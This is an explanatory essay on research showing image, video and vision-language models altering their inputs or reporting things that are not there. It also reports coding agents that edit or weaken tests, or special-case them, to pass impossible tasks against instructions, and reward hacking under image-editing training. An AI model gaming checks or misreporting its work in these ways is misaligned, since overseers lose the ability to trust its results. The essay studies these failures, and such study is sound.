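Yet Seedance 2.0 completed the task but broke one or more rules in at least 27 per cent of its videos. This minimum follows from the published averages. The judge rated completion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Seedance 2.0 averaged 0.705. If a share F of its videos got the full mark, the others got at most 0.5 each, so the average could be at most F + (1 − F)/2. F must therefore be at least 41 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the videos were complete with no broken rules, and subtracting these leaves at least 27 per cent.

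Scoring the process also changes which model ranks first on puzzles such as mazes and the Tower of Hanoi. Seedance 2.0 averaged 64.8 for completion, and MiniMax-H3 averaged 59.0. But MiniMax-H3 scored higher for following the rules, 80.8 to 64.8, and higher overall, 50.6 to 44.6.

He and colleagues sort the failures into physical collapse, rule violations and objects that don't stay the same. Under rule violations, they note that a model sometimes reaches a plausible final state by "directly altering the target scene" and skipping the expected procedure. In another example, a second car appears partway through a maze. If the last frame shows a car on the goal square, a viewer can't tell from that frame whether it is the car that started. Like VIPER, the paper doesn't give a rate for each pattern.

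The maze checklist requires every wall to stay as it was in the supplied image, and the judge is given that image with each group of frames. But a continuous violation counts only once, so a wall that vanished in the first second and never came back would lower a video's score no more than one that flickered for a moment. Either video could still get a high score if the car reached the goal, but neither would count as a strict success. The judge is also less reliable on tasks about what is connected to what. When people preferred one of two videos on these tasks, its choice matched theirs 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent on tasks about how objects can be used.

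## When does cropping or rotating a picture change the question?

A crop or a rotation changes the question when the answer depends on something the operation removed or moved, such as the number of objects or the direction of an arrow. It does no harm when the answer depends only on what the operation preserves, such as the words on a sign. Models that answer in text now crop and rotate pictures while working out an answer, and the user may receive only the text, so they can't compare the altered picture with the original.

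### How models crop while they reason

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, zoom, rotate and flip a user's picture during their chain of thought. OpenAI reported 95.7 per cent accuracy with these tools on V*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in large photographs. It also warned that the models might perform redundant operations, or misread a picture even after a correct operation. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT, but the method is now common in open models, whose details are public.

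Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write one run of such a model as

τ = (z₁, v₁, …, z_K, v_K, z_K₊₁, ŷ)

where each z is a stretch of reasoning, each v a crop and ŷ the final answer. The model ends a stretch of reasoning by requesting a region. A program cuts that region out of the picture, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation, where the full picture also remains. Some models, such as DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL, request a region through a fixed cropping tool. Others, such as Thyme and CodeV, write Python code, which can also rotate the picture or change its contrast.

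Cropping helps because a model can take in only so much detail from one picture, so large photographs often have to be shrunk. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ViEBench, a set of 200 questions. The evidence for a perception question in this set fills 0.32 per cent of the picture on average. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, that is a square about 196 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width reduces the square to about 49 pixels wide, and a crop from the full-size file restores the lost detail.

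### Three small cases

Write A(q, I) for the correct answer to question q about picture I, and T for the transformation. The model can use T(I) in place of I if

A(q, T(I)) = A(q, I)

and otherwise it has to convert the answer or go back to the original. The table assumes that the crop contains the whole of the object in question.

| Question | After a crop | After a quarter turn | After enlargement |
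|---|---|---|---|
| What does the sign say? | Same | Same | Same |
| Is there a bird? | "Yes" carries over, "no" doesn't | Same | Same |
| How many birds are there? | May be too low | Same | Same |
| Which way does the arrow point? | Same | Changes | Same |
| Where is the bird, in pixels? | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Suppose a picture has seven birds and the model's crop includes only four of them. "Four" is the correct count for the crop but not for the original. No formula can convert it to seven because the crop has no information about the other three birds, so the model has to look at the rest of the picture.

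If an arrow points up and the model turns the picture 90 degrees clockwise, perhaps to read a label, the arrow in the turned copy points right. Unlike the missing birds, this error can be reversed by turning the answer 90 degrees anticlockwise, which gives "up" again. If the user photographed a page sideways, "which way does it point?" may refer to the page and not to the photograph, so the model should specify which one its answer refers to.

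The last case is a position. A model cuts a crop whose top-left corner is at (600, 400) in the original, enlarges it twice and finds a bird at (200, 100) in the enlarged crop. If (x₀, y₀) is the corner, s the enlargement and (u, v) the position in the crop, the position in the original is

x = x₀ + u/s, y = y₀ + v/s

which gives x = 600 + 200/2 = 700 and y = 400 + 100/2 = 450. A model that forgot to divide by two would report (800, 500), which is about 112 pixels away. That is enough to miss a small object altogether. If the model took a crop of a crop, it has to apply the formula once for each, starting with the last.

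The numbers used to convert points in a crop back to positions in the original picture must describe the crop that the program made, which may differ from the one the model specified. For example, the program that runs CodeV's code moves out-of-range coordinates to the edge of the picture. If the code specifies a crop starting 50 pixels to the left of the picture, the actual crop starts at the edge. Using the specified corner would then put every point 50 pixels too far left.

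### Does the crop contain the object?

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, tested whether models' crops on V* were relevant to the question. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. A run counted as faithful if at least one crop did. Among correct answers, 57 per cent were faithful for DeepEyes and 43 per cent for Pixel Reasoner, another open model. Hou and colleagues then trained CodeV with a reward for relevant crops. It answered 84.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and 68.0 per cent both correctly and with a relevant crop, so about 80 per cent of its correct answers were faithful.

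Thyme answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but it made a relevant crop and answered correctly on only 7.0 per cent. Hou and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of its runs used a visual tool, and that it often reasoned as though it had a cropped image when it had not made one.

ViEBench replaces the judge model with boxes that experts drew around the evidence. A crop counts as correct if it covers more than half of the box, or if the box fills more than half of the crop. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, split by whether its crop was correct.

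| Model | Perception: right crop / wrong crop | Reasoning: right crop / wrong crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 41 / 38 | 27 / 33 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 54 / 24 | 40 / 23 |
| Mini-o3 | 65 / 8 | 47 / 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 / 9 | 57 / 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71 / 9 | 56 / 17 |

Nearly half of DeepEyes's correct perception answers came with a wrong crop, compared with about one in nine for Qwen3-VL-32B. The test is lenient, since a "crop" of the entire picture would pass, so the wrong crops really did miss most of the evidence. (Thyme is missing from the table because its figures are hard to interpret. It supposedly located the evidence in 38 per cent of perception questions but zoomed in only 16 per cent.)

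A model can answer correctly after a wrong crop because it still has the full picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model on which DeepEyes was built, got 74 per cent of the perception questions right without cropping, and DeepEyes got 79 per cent. Many of the questions evidently didn't need a crop, although Li and colleagues designed them to require one.

Good crops tend to accompany correct answers. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) introduced the TreeBench benchmark and found that models located the evidence less precisely when they answered wrongly. *SIEVES* (2026) reports that o3's higher accuracy on V* came with much better localization, while Pixel Reasoner was often right despite weak crops. But neither correlation shows that the crop produced the answer, since some objects are easier both to find and to describe.

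### What happens when the crop is swapped

Replacing a model's crops is a direct way to test whether it uses them. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on V* and returned a random region of the same picture whenever a model asked for a crop. They also tested each model with no cropping tool.

| Model | Own crops | Random crops | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
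| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 84.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 82.3% |

DeepEyes performed equally well with its own crops, random crops and no crops, so its cropping did not help on this benchmark. Thyme's result is weaker evidence because it seldom crops. The last three models did better with their own crops, but their accuracy collapsed when the crops were random, partly because they ran out of turns. Mini-o3 often detected that it had received the wrong region and kept requesting another, and it reached the turn limit in 84.8 per cent of runs. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly.

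They also measured individual crops. Let g be the model's probability for the correct option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one. The contribution of a crop is

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

with everything before the crop held fixed. (VEG stands for "visual evidence gain".) The contribution was below 0.01 in size for 81 per cent of DeepEyes's crops, 56 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29 per cent of Mini-o3's. Qwen3-VL-8B often had nothing left to gain, because g was already above 0.95 before 64 per cent of its crops. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found much the same in two trained agents, which often called tools on questions they could already answer and failed to repair the ones they got wrong.

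To study what models write about a crop, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop on V* with either one centred on the target or a random one that missed it. They then used a judge model to record whether the next stretch of reasoning described the target as visible.

| Model | Claims to see an absent target | Denies seeing a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
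| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

They trained their own model, FaithTwI, mainly on questions where a correct crop improves the answer. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner also reported the target in at least 95 per cent of plain grey or black images. People who labelled a sample of the replaced crops agreed with the judge 95.6 per cent of the time, so these rates are probably sound.

A simple explanation for DeepEyes's false claims is that it wrote its final answer before the crop arrived on 83.7 per cent of the questions. When asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it described the cart as green, chose that option and only then zoomed in. Pixel Reasoner answered early much less often, so its false claims need another explanation.

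CodeV scored highly for relevant crops because it usually cropped the right region, but when it received a crop centred on the target, it usually denied that the target was there. Its high score therefore doesn't show that it recognised the target in its crops. Hou and colleagues had taken its sensitivity to replaced crops as evidence that it relied on the crops. When they were replaced, its reasoning changed in 79 to 90 per cent of runs, though its answer changed in only 8 to 10 per cent. A model that rejects nearly every crop would also zoom again after a bad one, so retrying doesn't show that CodeV checked the crop.

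### The missing measurement

The closest these studies come to a false report of success is a model falsely claiming to see something in a black image. None of them measures how often a crop or rotation leads a model to give an answer that is true of the transformed picture but false of the original. They measure how often crops are irrelevant or ignored, which is a different problem, since a model that ignores its crops can't be misled by them.

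The existing tests would accept the crop with four birds. Hou and colleagues' judge accepts any crop that shows a relevant object. In ViEBench, if the experts' box held seven evenly spaced birds in a row, a crop of four would cover about 57 per cent of the box and pass. If the model then answered "four", ViEBench would record a correct crop and a wrong answer, as it would for a model that misread a label. Such entries made up 3 to 28 per cent of results for the models in the table above, but nobody has published how many came from a changed question.

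Measuring whether a crop changed the question a model answered would require two answer keys, one for the original picture and one for the crop. If the original shows seven objects and the crop shows four, an answer of four would indicate that the model counted the objects in the crop instead of the original. Rotated pictures also need two keys. V* is poorly suited to detecting either problem because most of its questions concern the attributes of one object or the relation between two.

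### Models that draw their own pictures

A crop leaves things out, but every pixel in it comes from the original. A picture the model draws for itself can also contain things that were never in the original. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) accordingly separates tools for inspecting a picture from tools that put reasoning steps on a visual canvas.

In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such drawings help. The benchmark has 3,000 questions in 30 subtasks, from geometry to sliding puzzles. Many of the models are "unified", meaning one system both reads and generates images. Each model either answered directly or first generated a picture, such as a diagram with extra lines, and then answered with both the original and the new picture in view.

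Drawing first lowered overall accuracy for six of the seven unified models listed under both methods in the main results. Ovis-U1 fell furthest, from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent, while Bagel rose slightly, from 35.8 to 36.1. Bagel's gains came largely from puzzles with many steps, where a drawing can record the current position. Its score rose from 2.1 to 28.1 per cent on mazes and from 0.9 to 19.5 on sliding puzzles. Ovis-U1's score fell from 13.4 to 0.3 per cent on mazes and from 33.4 to 0.7 on sliding puzzles.

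Wen and colleagues describe the gains on these puzzles as consistent, but only four of the seven models improved on mazes, one of them by 0.3 points. ILLUME+ improved from 6.93 to 12.87, the same score that three other models got by answering directly. Four models are unlikely to get identical scores by solving mazes, so perhaps they all gave the same stock answer and it earned partial credit.

It is less clear how well the drawings preserve the original. The instructions for mazes require everything except the moving dot to stay identical, and those for sliding puzzles require the tile colours to match to the pixel. But the published scores for these puzzles assess the moves the model writes down, so they don't measure how often the drawings meet these requirements. GPT-4o rated the drawings from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instructions, their visual quality and their relevance.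 GPT-4o paired with OpenAI's image generator averaged 3.73, Bagel 2.86 and Show-o2 1.34. The examples of failure include geometric figures with distorted angles or missing labels, and a chart redrawn as something other than a chart.

Bad drawings harmed some models more than others. On chart questions, Ovis-U1's drawings scored 1.24 on average, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 32 per cent. Bagel's drawings also scored poorly, averaging 1.96, but its accuracy fell only from 92 to 91 per cent. Bagel's answers may not have depended on its chart drawings, much as DeepEyes's answers did not depend on its crops.

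Highly rated drawings didn't guarantee better answers either. In geometry, GPT-4o paired with the image generator scored 4.69 for its drawings and 4.72 for how well its answers fitted the drawings and the question, but its accuracy was 27 per cent, the same as GPT-4o's without drawing. On spatial questions, its drawings scored 4.35, but accuracy was 27 per cent with them and 36 per cent without. GPT-4o was rating a system it was part of, so the ratings may be generous. An answer can also fit a drawing perfectly and still be wrong because the drawing differs from the original.

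### Checking a text answer

When a model answers in text, a reader has to check the log of transformations to see how it changed the picture, as they would check the output picture of an image model. The log should list every crop, rotation, flip and enlargement in order, with the coordinates the program actually used. That would be enough for a reader to catch a model describing a crop it never made.

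The evaluator then converts the answer back to the original picture. The rules above convert positions and directions, but counts have to be recomputed from positions. Suppose the model covers the picture with two overlapping crops and finds four birds in each. After conversion, one bird from the left crop and one from the right are at the same place, so there are 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 birds. Zhao and colleagues use this method to locate objects when preparing training questions. They search overlapping tiles, convert the boxes to the original's coordinates and merge the duplicates. Answers from a picture the model drew can't be converted back, because the model may have moved or invented anything in it.

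Finally, the evaluator repeats the question with the full original picture, in a new conversation without the crops, the drawings or the earlier answer. If the model now counts seven birds where it had counted four, the crop probably changed the question. Matching counts are weaker evidence that the question stayed the same, because a model whose answer is fixed before it processes the crop will probably give the same answer twice. A small object may also be unreadable at full-picture scale. In either case, a person can check whether the bird is at the converted position, (700, 450) in the example above.

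## Why do models change what they were given?

Models can change what they were given because they generate the whole output from scratch, usually without a rule that preserves the original. This doesn't explain why so many of the changes make a problem look solved. Patterns learned in training probably account for part of that tendency, and training that rewards successful-looking results can make it worse. There is no good evidence so far that an image or video model picks an easier problem on purpose.

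### From the original to the output

A model that edits pictures by removing noise handles the original in roughly four steps. This account follows Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026). *When Rubrics Fail* studies virtual try-on, where a model uses a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment to show the person wearing it.

1. An encoder compresses each supplied picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent.
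2. The program cuts these latents into patches and joins them into one sequence with patches of random noise.
3. A neural network reads the whole sequence and gradually turns the noise into the latent of a new picture.
4. A decoder converts the new latent into pixels.

The output comes entirely from the patches that began as noise. The original's patches influence how the network changes the noise, but no step copies them into the output. If a wall in the output matches a wall in the original, the network has redrawn it.

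Many video models, including Wan 2.2, learn to remove noise in the same way. Let x₀ be the latent of a finished picture or video and ε random noise. In training, the network receives the mixture

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

for some t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict v = ε − x₀. Its prediction also gives an estimate of the finished result at any stage:

x̂₀ = x_t − t·v

The training error is the squared error of the prediction averaged over the whole latent, with no extra weight for walls or clues. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a ten-pixel gap in a wall covers about 0.004 per cent of the area. Drawing the gap by mistake adds almost nothing to the error, but it may open a shortcut through the maze. Compression also makes thin walls harder to preserve, because encoders commonly turn each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one short list of numbers, and a wall two pixels thick is a small detail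 within a block.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEdit*, measured how well editing models preserve the part of a picture outside the edit. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/d)

where d is the root-mean-square difference between two pictures on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editing model, scored 24.2 decibels, so d was typically about 16. That could mean a faint change everywhere, a few badly altered objects or a slight shift of the whole picture.

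Editing inside a mask can avoid the problem. Let m be 1 where the task allows changes and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the picture the model generates. A program can then compute every pixel of the output as

e = m·g + (1 − m)·x

Outside the mask, e equals the original x even if the model copied it badly. But a system may use a mask only as input to the network. Ikezogwo and colleagues use one to hide the old garment, and their method does not paste the original background back at the end, so their model could change the background and sometimes did.

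### Four explanations

Here are four possible reasons for the changes, with what each would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Weak hold on the original | Changes also appear where they don't help, and better copying removes them without improving the answers |
| Learned pull towards pictures that look solved | Changes cluster where they complete the picture, even when the instruction forbids them |
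| Training that rewards the outcome | Preservation gets worse during such training and recovers when the reward includes it |
| Deliberate choice of an easier task | Changes become more common when the original is too hard, and the network represents both the original and the substitute |

These explanations are compatible. A weak hold leaves room for changes, while a learned pull or a reward may determine which changes occur.

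OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 copied the hard mazes of Cai and colleagues far better than GPT-4o did, but it usually drew its path through the walls. Copying a maze and solving it therefore seem to be separate abilities, and better copying mainly replaced altered mazes with wrong solutions. This is consistent with the idea that models change inputs because they have trouble preserving the original.

Models may still tend to produce pictures that look solved. A line that reaches the target through a wall looks nearly as finished as one that reaches it through a gap. According to the judge model, 81 to 90 per cent of GPT-image-1.5's pictures had a continuous path to the target, so this tendency may have persisted even as copying improved.

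### Did Veo 3 correct the Sudoku?

Veo 3 changed a 4 to a 2 in a small Sudoku, which removed a conflict. This edit looks more purposeful, and Cai and colleagues call it self-reflective. Elsewhere, they describe the model's repeated changes to clues as "temporal instability rather than deliberate correction", and that description has more support.

Random changes would often remove conflicts too. Each cell in a 4×4 Sudoku shares a row, column or box with seven others. Veo 3 filled its grids about as accurately as random digits would. If one cell in a random grid changes to a different digit, the number of those seven cells that match it stays the same about 21 per cent of the time. By symmetry, it falls about 40 per cent of the time and rises just as often.

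One helpful change is therefore very weak evidence of correction, especially since Veo 3 had just spoiled a correct digit in the same grid. To show correction, helpful changes would have to outnumber harmful ones across many videos, and Cai and colleagues don't report that count.

### An early route and a moving gift

*Video Models Reason Early* decoded Wan 2.2's estimate x̂₀ during generation to find when the elf's route across the frozen lake is settled. It mapped how much movement each cell of the maze contained and compared that map with the finished video's. After 5 of the 40 steps, the two maps were already 93 per cent similar on average across 163 small mazes. Starting from different noise changed the pattern of movement by 68 per cent on the paper's measure, while adding noise back partway through changed it by at most 25 per cent. So the route depends largely on the initial noise,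 and later steps mostly sharpen the picture.

This suggests one way an obstacle might disappear. If the early route runs through a wall, the later steps have to draw either a figure crossing the wall or a scene without the wall. This is a conjecture, because the researchers tracked movement, not the layout. They also left the gift's cell out of the comparison, so we can't tell from their data when the gift's position is settled.

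On long routes, Wan 2.2 sometimes made the gift slide towards the elf, or made a second elf appear near the gift and reach it. The instructions ruled out new characters and changes to the layout, but they also required the video to end with the elf touching the gift. The researchers attribute these failures to the length of the video. A clip lasts about five seconds, and even with the best early routes selected, the success rate fell below 10 per cent for routes of 13 or more steps.

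Some specially built mazes make a better test. In the "detour" mazes, the gift is only two cells from the elf, but a lake makes the route between them long. The last column below is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures in which the gift moved.

| Maze | Shortest route | Videos that solved it | Videos in which the gift moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1–2 moves | 60% | 13% |
| Mostly lake, with one corridor | 3–7 moves | 69% | 8% |
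| Detour, 4×4 | 8 moves | 29% | 57% |
| Detour, 6×6 | 12 moves | 0% | 36% |

The gift moved even in the trivial mazes, where the elf needed only a step or two and moving the gift gained almost nothing. The model's failure to keep the original image fixed explains this well, but it doesn't explain why the rate jumped to 57 per cent on the small detours, where the movement brought the elf and the gift together. The ending described in the instruction must also have influenced the video.

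If the model were choosing an easier task, the gift should have moved most often on the 12-move detours, which the model never solved. Instead, the gift moved less often on those than on the 8-move detours. This is only weak evidence against a deliberate choice, because the comparison includes very few mazes (only two of the small detours).

In another set of mazes, a single square of lake separated the elf from the gift. The most common failure there was the elf walking straight into the lake. Together, these results suggest that models tend to close a short visible gap by moving either the elf or the gift.

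The second video model in the study, HunyuanVideo 1.5, broke the maze's rules in 77.5 per cent of its failures on 4×4 mazes, compared with 32.5 per cent for Wan 2.2. The researchers suspect that the cause is HunyuanVideo's faster generation method, which uses 8 steps where Wan 2.2 uses 40. That would fit the idea that the original maze only weakly constrains what the model generates, but the two models also differ in other ways.

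Video models learn largely by continuing videos from the web, and common patterns in those videos can affect what the models generate. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 scored 0.74 at separating objects from their surroundings when asked for a green background, and 0.66 when asked for a white one. They suggest that green screens in the training data may be the reason. Maze videos probably tend to end with somebody reaching the exit, which would teach a model to show that ending but not to keep the walls in place. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations by changing the training videos.

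### When the reward covers only the result

Many models are trained further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a program or judge model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score reflects only how well the model carried out the edit, damage to the rest of the image or video does not lower it.

Wu and colleagues measured this most clearly. They compared FLUX.1 Kontext before training, after training with Edit-R1, an existing method that uses a vision-language model as the judge, and after training with their own method, which also rewards similarity outside the edited region.

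| Version | Judged quality of the edits | PSNR outside the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 6.29 | 24.2 |
| After Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 |
| After CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 |

With Edit-R1, the edits improved but the squared error outside them more than tripled. With CoCoEdit, the edits improved almost as much and preservation got slightly better. All three versions share a base model, so an inherent inability to copy can't explain the drop. (CoCoEdit also changes the training data and the objective, so the similarity reward may not deserve all the credit.)

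A judge that looks at the whole picture can also miss changes to the original. Wu and colleagues show edited pictures in which people's postures differ but the judge's scores are identical. *PreserveReward* (2026) reports that even advanced open vision-language models make substantial errors when judging preservation, and that larger models aren't necessarily more reliable.

Rewarding preservation in the wrong way causes the opposite failure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, scored execution E, meaning how well the model made the requested edit, and consistency C, meaning how well it kept the rest. They began with the reward 0.5E + 0.5C. An untouched picture earns 0.5 under this formula without any editing, and the model learned to return pictures almost identical to the originals. Their replacement was

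R = E(0.6 + 0.4C)

which gives an untouched picture nothing.

This reward was meant for ordinary edits and would be risky for puzzles. A perfect copy of an unsolved maze has E = 0 and earns 0. A completely redrawn maze with a neat solution has C = 0 but earns 0.6 if the judge accepts the solution as a successful edit. Training would then favour redrawing the maze over leaving it unsolved.

These experiments show that outcome rewards can make models worse at preserving their input. Since none of them involved studying how OpenAI trained GPT-4o or Sora 2, they don't establish that such rewards caused those models to alter mazes.

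### The background in virtual try-on

Ikezogwo and colleagues' study is an interesting case because its reward did cover preservation. They fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext on clothing photographs and then gave it 60 steps of reinforcement learning. For each person and garment, the model made 12 pictures. GPT-5-mini scored each picture from 0 to 1 on five points:

- how well the garment fits on the body
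- whether its colour, pattern and texture are right
- realism
- lighting
- source integrity, meaning that the face, hair and background are unchanged

The judge was told to count the errors on each point internally and return only scores and a short summary. The reward R was the average of the five scores, adjusted to make different prompts comparable. Training then used the best four and worst four pictures and rated each by its advantage,

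Â = (R − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R)

so a picture gained or lost influence according to how it compared with other attempts at the same task.

They also tried three other rewards. A checklist of pass-or-fail items led to blurred fabric, probably because smooth cloth passes more items. A single overall score led to stronger colours and contrast. Asking the judge to list every error gave scores that were too erratic to train on. In one group, a picture that lacked the garment's long sleeves got a perfect score because the judge listed no errors, while a picture with the sleeves lost points for two smaller faults.

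The test used 700 pairs in which the old and new garments differed as much as possible. The new garment was laid flat in half of the pairs and worn by someone in the other half. GPT-5 scored the results.

| Measure | Flat garment: before → after | Worn garment: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error count | 6.02 → 5.31 | 5.49 → 5.20 |
| Garment fit | 0.793 → 0.873 | 0.835 → 0.882 |
| Source integrity | 0.914 → 0.933 | 0.902 → 0.910 |

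The main remaining failure was that, when the two supplied pictures had very different backgrounds, the model sometimes changed the one behind the person to match the one behind the garment. Ikezogwo and colleagues classify this as reward hacking.

That label may be right, but the results don't establish it. Average source integrity rose during the training, and a second judge from another company, Qwen3.6, also scored it higher afterwards. The same failure could occur if the model keeps track of the original poorly, because the patches of both pictures sit in one sequence and the network may mix up their backgrounds. Settling the question would require counts of altered backgrounds before and after the reinforcement learning, which the study doesn't give. Backgrounds made up about a quarter of the source integrity problems the judge flagged, fewer than changed poses and limbs (38 per cent)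 or faces and identity (30 per cent).

The reward could still have favoured pictures with this failure, because source integrity made up only a fifth of it. Suppose picture A scores 0.90 for fit and 0.80 for source integrity, picture B scores 0.75 and 0.92, and their other scores are equal. A's average is higher by (0.15 − 0.12)/5 = 0.006, so training favours A despite its worse background.

Source integrity also varied less between attempts than any other score. Its standard deviation was 0.060 to 0.074, compared with 0.102 to 0.170 for fit. When the five scores are averaged, which picture ranks highest depends largely on the scores that vary most, so source integrity has less influence. This is a better explanation than Ikezogwo and colleagues' argument that a small spread produces a small advantage, because dividing by a small standard deviation would make the advantage larger.

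### Reward hacking without an original

Text-to-image generation has no original image to preserve, but training models for it shows how closely a model's habits can follow its reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Janus-Pro with several rewards. They define reward hacking as improvement on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal that worsens performance on that goal.

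A reward based on human preferences produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Rewards from an object detector and from a model that checks whether the picture matches the text produced simple scenes centred on the named objects. Under every reward, including a combination of two, the pictures contained distorted shapes, duplicated limbs or merged objects.

The scoring models were part of the cause. Hong and colleagues tested them on 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a clean picture with one that had such a fault. The preference model scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, just over half. A model that rates beauty did so in only 84, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143.

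An object detector that checks only for the requested object does not penalize extra ones. Similarly, a reward based only on whether an elf was touching the gift would not penalize a second elf. This parallel does not establish why Wan 2.2 generated the videos it did, because *Video Models Reason Early* did not examine how the model was trained.

### Where a false report of success can come from

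The text that a system returns with a picture may come from a different component and may even be written before the picture exists. For example, Veo's prompt rewriter finishes before the video is generated, so its text cannot be based on the video.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested which problems such a language model could solve by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the picture, couldn't reliably solve their mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation task, so they attribute those solutions, but not the Sudoku ones, to the video generator.

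A prompt rewriter could also cause alterations. If it wrote a wrong Sudoku solution into the prompt, or a route that the maze blocks, the text would contradict the picture, and the video generator could follow the text only by changing the picture. Comparing the rewritten prompts with the altered videos would show whether this happens.

A language model that writes a caption such as "I've circled the raccoon" can be reporting what the picture shows only if it received the finished picture first. Otherwise it is repeating the request or predicting the result, much as DeepEyes described objects before it received its crops. To notice that the raccoon wasn't in the original picture, the model needs to see that picture too.

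Wiedemer and colleagues mention no component of Veo that inspects the finished video. In a product that does write captions, a false caption alone wouldn't show whether the language model had processed the finished picture, because it could have done so and still missed the error. A developer could test this by replacing the picture with an obviously wrong one just before the language model writes the caption. If the caption stayed the same across many trials, it probably didn't depend on the picture.

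### What would count as evidence of intent

To show that a model altered a problem on purpose, researchers would first need evidence that it had represented the original correctly. For example, they might read the position of a wall in the original from the network's internal activity while the model draws a gap there. Without such evidence, a copying error remains the simpler explanation.

The alterations should also depend on what they achieve, so they should be common when the original problem is beyond the model's ability, rare when it is easy, and perhaps rarer still when the instruction warns that a program will compare the output with the original. The strongest evidence would come from changing whatever inside the network represents the task's difficulty or the expected reward, and finding that the rate of alterations changes with it.

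None of the experiments above does this. Decoding x̂₀ shows which picture is forming but not why. *Video Models Reason Early* uses the words "cheats" and "choose" when describing the moving gift, but it puts them in quotation marks, and it measures routes and failures.

Language models sometimes write out a plan to cheat before carrying it out, but video generators produce no written reasoning to examine. In systems where a language model plans the picture, the most practical place to look for a plan to cheat would be the language model's reasoning and the prompt it sends to the generator.

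## How does this differ from shortcuts in text and code?

When a coding model edits a test, it changes a separate file in a separate step and often writes down its reason. An image model that changes a maze does so while drawing its answer and leaves no such record. An altered problem can appear solved in both cases, but the coding model leaves much better evidence of what happened.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

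Programmers check their work with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected value. A coding agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as a text editor, can often open and change these tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests that a correct program would fail.

ImpossibleBench takes bug reports from SWE-bench and contest problems from LiveCodeBench and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a test might require f(2) = 5 when the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. Agents are instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a flawed one. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the instructions or the specification.

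GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79 per cent of their passes on those tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing, where the code detects a test and returns the expected value. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory comparisons were both true. Test editing is the closer match to redrawing a maze, because special-casing leaves the tests unchanged and passes them with a wrong answer.

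These rates show success that an evaluator credited, not what the agents told their users.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on 348 of the conflicting tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29 per cent of them. The rate rose to 74 per cent when the model also had notes it had written while repairing tests that really were out of date. Such notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

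Liang and colleagues also built 50 cases with a correct test and a broken program that the agent can't edit. In one, a permission check gives administrator rights to an unknown role. Agents with notes weakened some of these tests by rewriting the expected value, or by changing the input so the test no longer reached the fault.

Tampering doesn't always help a coding model pass. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reviewed coding runs by its model Qwen-Turbo, which passed 60 per cent of the time overall. The team found tampering with tests in 3.69 per cent of runs, and 47 per cent of those passed. It found tampering with the program that runs the tests in 8.25 per cent, and 41 per cent of those passed. These pass rates may be lower because the team had already closed several loopholes, or because agents tamper more when they are stuck.

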